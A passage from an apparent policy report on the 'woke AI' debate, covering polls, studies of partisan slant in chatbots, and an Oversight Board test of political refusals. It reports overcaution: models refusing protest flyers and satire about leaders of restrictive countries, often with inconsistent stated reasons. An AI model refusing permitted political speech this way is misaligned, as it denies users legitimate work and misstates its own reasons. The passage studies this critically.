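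The influence of culture-war framing is harder to judge in the case of CAISI. It had testing agreements with five leading developers by May 2026, but in June officials told it to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. That fight appears to be about control rather than "woke AI".

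Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften the findings to please the industry, while others expect closer ties to the White House to bring the centre more money. For now, outsiders cannot read the centre's assessments of whether a model's safeguards hold.

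## What the public wants, and what tests of chatbots show

People who want chatbots to refuse less and people who want them to refuse more both claim to speak for the public. Recent polls mostly ask about AI in general, so they provide limited evidence for either side. Studies in which ordinary Americans rate chatbots' answers are more useful.

### What people look for in an AI service

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports online panel surveys of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans from March 2024. The American survey opened eight days after Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, so many respondents had probably just heard about the pictures. Respondents rated how important four criteria were to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

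| Criterion, as the survey described it | US average | German average |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the service consistently gives accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety: measures stop the AI from producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias: efforts to ensure fairness across different groups of people | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting ideals: the AI encourages positive values and portrays "an aspirational view of society" | 4.55 | 4.43 |

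Germans clearly favored safety over reducing bias, by about half a point. Among Americans the difference was 0.11 points, which is too small to matter much. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's distinction between safety as a widely shared goal and bias reduction as a contested one therefore fits their German results better than their American ones. The larger drop in American support, a full point, was between reducing bias and promoting ideals.

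That drop is relevant to the dispute over Gemini. A company that adds variety to pictures of judges may be correcting a skew in its training data, or it may be showing society as it ought to be. Critics assumed the second. If Americans much prefer the first aim, as the survey suggests, their opinion of the pictures would depend partly on which explanation they had heard.

Supporters of the Democratic Party and the German Greens gave all four criteria more weight than other respondents did. The party gap on reducing bias was larger in Germany, although "woke AI" is mainly an American complaint. The survey's wording may have hidden some of the American disagreement. The survey defined bias reduction in terms of "fairness and equity" between groups, which sounds like a progressive aim, but a Republican annoyed by ChatGPT's poem about Biden could also have wanted a less biased chatbot.

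People who strongly supported free speech gave more weight to accuracy, safety and reducing bias than other respondents did. By contrast, research on social media has often found that supporters of free speech resist moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a machine's output as speech in the way they do a person's post. If so, accusations of "censorship" may persuade fewer people when they are about chatbots. A simpler explanation is that some respondents rate everything as important, including free speech.

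The safety criterion comes closest to measuring what people think about refusals, but nearly anyone can favour preventing harmful content. Survey respondents were not asked how many harmless requests they would let a chatbot decline in order to prevent it.

It also can't show whether the label "woke AI" changes anyone's mind. That would take an experiment in which some people read that a refusal was a bug and others read that it was censorship, or in which half the sample was told that a safety rule came from a Republican and the other half that the same rule came from a Democrat. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call for experiments on how people respond to concrete changes in AI systems, but their survey describes the changes only in the abstract.

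### Worry about AI in autumn 2026

In September 2026, most Americans in both parties thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted from 24 to 28 September, about two and a half weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The poll found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

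The parties differ more over how dangerous AI is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. Some Republicans may have been following Trump, who had largely dismissed the risks. Democrats may also have had other harms in mind, since the parties were far apart in the AP-NORC poll on whether the government should prioritise protecting the environment from AI.

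Safety rules in general were popular. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Support that high almost certainly crosses party lines. If Republicans made up 30 per cent of the sample, for example, more than half of them must have supported the standards, even if every other respondent did. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who back stricter AI "guardrails".

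None of this shows what people think about refusals. Three people could tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast for different reasons. A translator who fears for her job has no particular reason to care what chatbots refuse. Someone who fears that AI will be used to design a virus wants more refusals, while someone who thinks a few companies in California are deciding what everybody may read wants fewer. "Guardrails" is just as ambiguous, and so is keeping AI "under human control", which about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC should be a priority for the government. A critic of "woke AI" could agree with that and mean that the user should be in control.

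Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Refusals are one of the main defences against that kind of harm, so this is some evidence that the public would back refusing dangerous requests, but it has little bearing on whether they would back refusing requests for jokes about senators.

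The public also favoured neither party on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent said the Democrats would handle AI better and 21 per cent said the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither.

### How slanted Americans find the answers

Early researchers gave ChatGPT political questionnaires. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford instead had Americans judge the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 judgements, or about 18 each.

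Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. The Democrats' agreement is more persuasive than the Republicans' because Democrats had no obvious reason to complain. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a leftward slant in nearly every model's answer. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral.

An accurate answer may seem slanted to people whose party disputes the facts in it. The researchers also found that a short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and left people more satisfied. At least part of the perceived slant therefore came from how the answers were presented, and a company could reduce it without retraining the model.

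In a second test, in June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots. Instead of asking readers, it recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7 per cent and presented both sides in the rest.

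Each of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 30. If the Post asked 30 questions, Claude and Grok were one answer apart, which is too small a difference to rank them by. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss.

Counting sides is a flawed test because some questions don't deserve two. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics the conservative position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights. That objection is fair for particular questions, but it doesn't cover the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against although most Americans have supported it for decades.

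### Neutrality as balanced approval

A test of slant can also reward an unhelpful chatbot. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no slant and still please nobody. Their May 2026 study proposes that a neutral answer to a divisive question is one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval as equal as possible. This definition would count against a refusal that pleases nobody.

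They apply this in two steps. First, they discard any answer if another pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. Second, they choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval, |*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>|, where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two sides' scores.

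Suppose a user asks whether gun laws should be stricter, and supporters and opponents of stricter laws score five possible answers from 0 to 1.

| Invented answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for stricter laws | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Covers both sides but favours stricter laws | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Gives each side a fair paragraph | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
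| Argues against stricter laws | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | No |

The refusal treats both sides the same, so a test that measured only the gap would rank it first. This test eliminates it at the first step because both sides prefer every other answer. The fair paragraphs then rank first, with a gap of 0.02. By this standard, Amazon did not make Alexa neutral when it blocked the case for Harris as well as the case for Trump.

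For the actual study, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion and immigration. They took ten questions on each from Reddit, some calm and some angry. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or how the researchers had prompted it. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they approved of the answer, on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree") in steps of 0.25. The researchers tested the five models' ordinary answers, and also had GPT 5.4 write one-sided answers and balanced ones. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs.

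| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
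| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, told to be balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The largest gap for an ordinary answer, GPT's 0.12, is about half a step on the five-point scale. That is a real but moderate lean, and conservatives still approved of GPT's answers on average. Grok most resembles the refusal in the example. Its two scores are almost equal, but other answers usually pleased both sides more, and it reached the frontier on only one issue in 20.

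GPT's balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than its ordinary ones with conservatives and 0.03 lower with liberals. They scored only 0.06 below answers that took the reader's side. A company that made balance its default might therefore lose few customers, though the study measured approval of single answers, not whether anyone switched chatbots.

People objected more strongly to balanced answers on some issues. Conservatives' approval of an answer on abortion fell by 26 points when it added the other side, and liberals' approval of an answer on cutting police budgets fell by 14. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about a balanced answer on school vouchers.

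The models' political lean also varied by subject. On school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most models' ordinary answers pleased conservatives more than liberals. Grok sided with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation, and these slants partly cancel out in its average. Neither a single score nor a single viral screenshot can show this variation.

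Balanced approval suits questions about values, but it would be a poor way to decide whether vaccines work, since a false answer might please both sides about equally if it were vague enough. Stray and colleagues limited their study to values because they think any definition of neutrality has to deal with disagreements that facts alone cannot settle. They expect that having to win over opposing sides would also encourage accuracy, but they have not tested this and suggest that later studies could cover factual disputes.

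This test would be a reasonable choice for the government contractors who asked GSA for an established test of neutrality. Its main drawback is cost, because each new model would need thousands of human ratings. Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated respondents instead, but that would bring back the problem they see in companies' own tests, which rely on machines to judge what people will find fair.

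### Refusing to criticise foreign rulers

All of these slant tests compare liberal and conservative Americans. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) instead tests whether chatbots treat criticism of the authorities differently from place to place. In March 2026, researchers at the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and governments of ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States) have no such laws or do not enforce them.

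On average, the models refused 14 per cent of these requests about the freer places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, where no such law applied, and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly.

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
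| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

One of OpenAI's two models refused at nearly the same rate for both groups, 23 and 24 per cent. The Board's main text and its separate breakdown for Taiwan differ on several models, apparently because of swapped labels. The table follows the main text, which fits the rest of the study better.

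Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers criticising Trump and King Charles all five times it was asked for each, but refused all five times for China's president, Thailand's king and Saudi Arabia's crown prince. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, it said its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". In 2023, ChatGPT similarly cited Biden's status as a public figure when it declined to write a story calling him corrupt, then wrote the story about Trump.

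Gemini 3 Pro gave a different kind of reason, that it could not violate Thailand's *lèse-majesté* laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy. The Board could not determine what caused the pattern, and it warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable.

Caution is one possible cause. A Thai user who hands out such a flyer could go to prison, and several models mentioned the danger. But a model that refuses everyone to protect that user also refuses the exile in Brisbane, who is in much less danger and may be the only one able to protest. A company could instead have its model write the flyer and add a warning.

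Training data may also play a part. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a separate study, published in Nature in May, in which researchers found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models. ChatGPT said in English that China was not generally considered a democracy, but when asked in Chinese, it said this depended on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Since the Board asked everything in English, text in other languages could explain its results only indirectly.

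Factors other than a place's laws may explain the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 per cent of the requests about it, against 47.5 per cent for the other free places. Perhaps the model treats anything near the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive. The study also covers only ten places, which differ in many ways besides their laws, and thousands of repeated prompts cannot make up for that.

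The gap appeared only in requests for criticism. For both groups of countries, models declined to give political opinions 41 per cent of the time and refused more than 90 per cent of requests to justify or satirise violence. The models are therefore probably not reluctant to discuss restrictive countries in general.

American officials have paid some attention to foreign influence. Federal agencies may ask vendors about changes they made to satisfy other governments, and NIST lists tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But most of the models in the Board's test came from American companies, and nobody has shown that a government asked for these refusals. *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls the FTC's worry about companies with secret ideological aims "speculative" and urges free-speech advocates to take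 the Board's findings seriously.

### Which parts of the "woke AI" complaint hold up

Good evidence supports the complaint that chatbots' ordinary answers lean left. Three studies with quite different methods found this lean in most of the models they tested, and OpenAI's models leaned furthest in all three. The studies offer little support for the stronger charge in Trump's order, that progressive ideology makes models inaccurate, because they mostly used questions about policies and values and did not test whether the answers were false.

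The tests also offer little evidence that companies put the slant there on purpose. The social network Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers in the Post's test contained only left-leaning arguments. If a company that opposes the slant can still end up with it, other companies could have done so unintentionally. The Decoder thinks Grok learned from much the same data as its rivals, or even from their output. The only answer it suspects someone deliberately adjusted was on transgender rights, where Grok took an exclusively conservative position that matched Elon Musk's.

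There is much less evidence for the original complaint, that chatbots refuse to do for conservatives what they do for liberals. None of the three slant studies counted refusals by political side. Anthropic did count refusals in its test with matched prompts, and found few. The Board's finding that Claude would write flyers against Trump doesn't support the complaint, because its researchers asked only about serving leaders and so had no Democratic president to compare him with.

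Political pressure does not seem to have removed the slant. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving political quizzes to seven chatbots and concludes that only Grok had changed much in response to the political shift in Washington. Quizzes are a crude measure, but the Post's result for GPT-5.5, eleven months after Trump signed his order, also suggests that the slant remains. OpenAI had reported about 30 per cent less bias in its GPT-5 models. Both results could be right, because OpenAI grades answers against its own idea of objectivity, while the Post checked whether the other side's arguments appeared at all.
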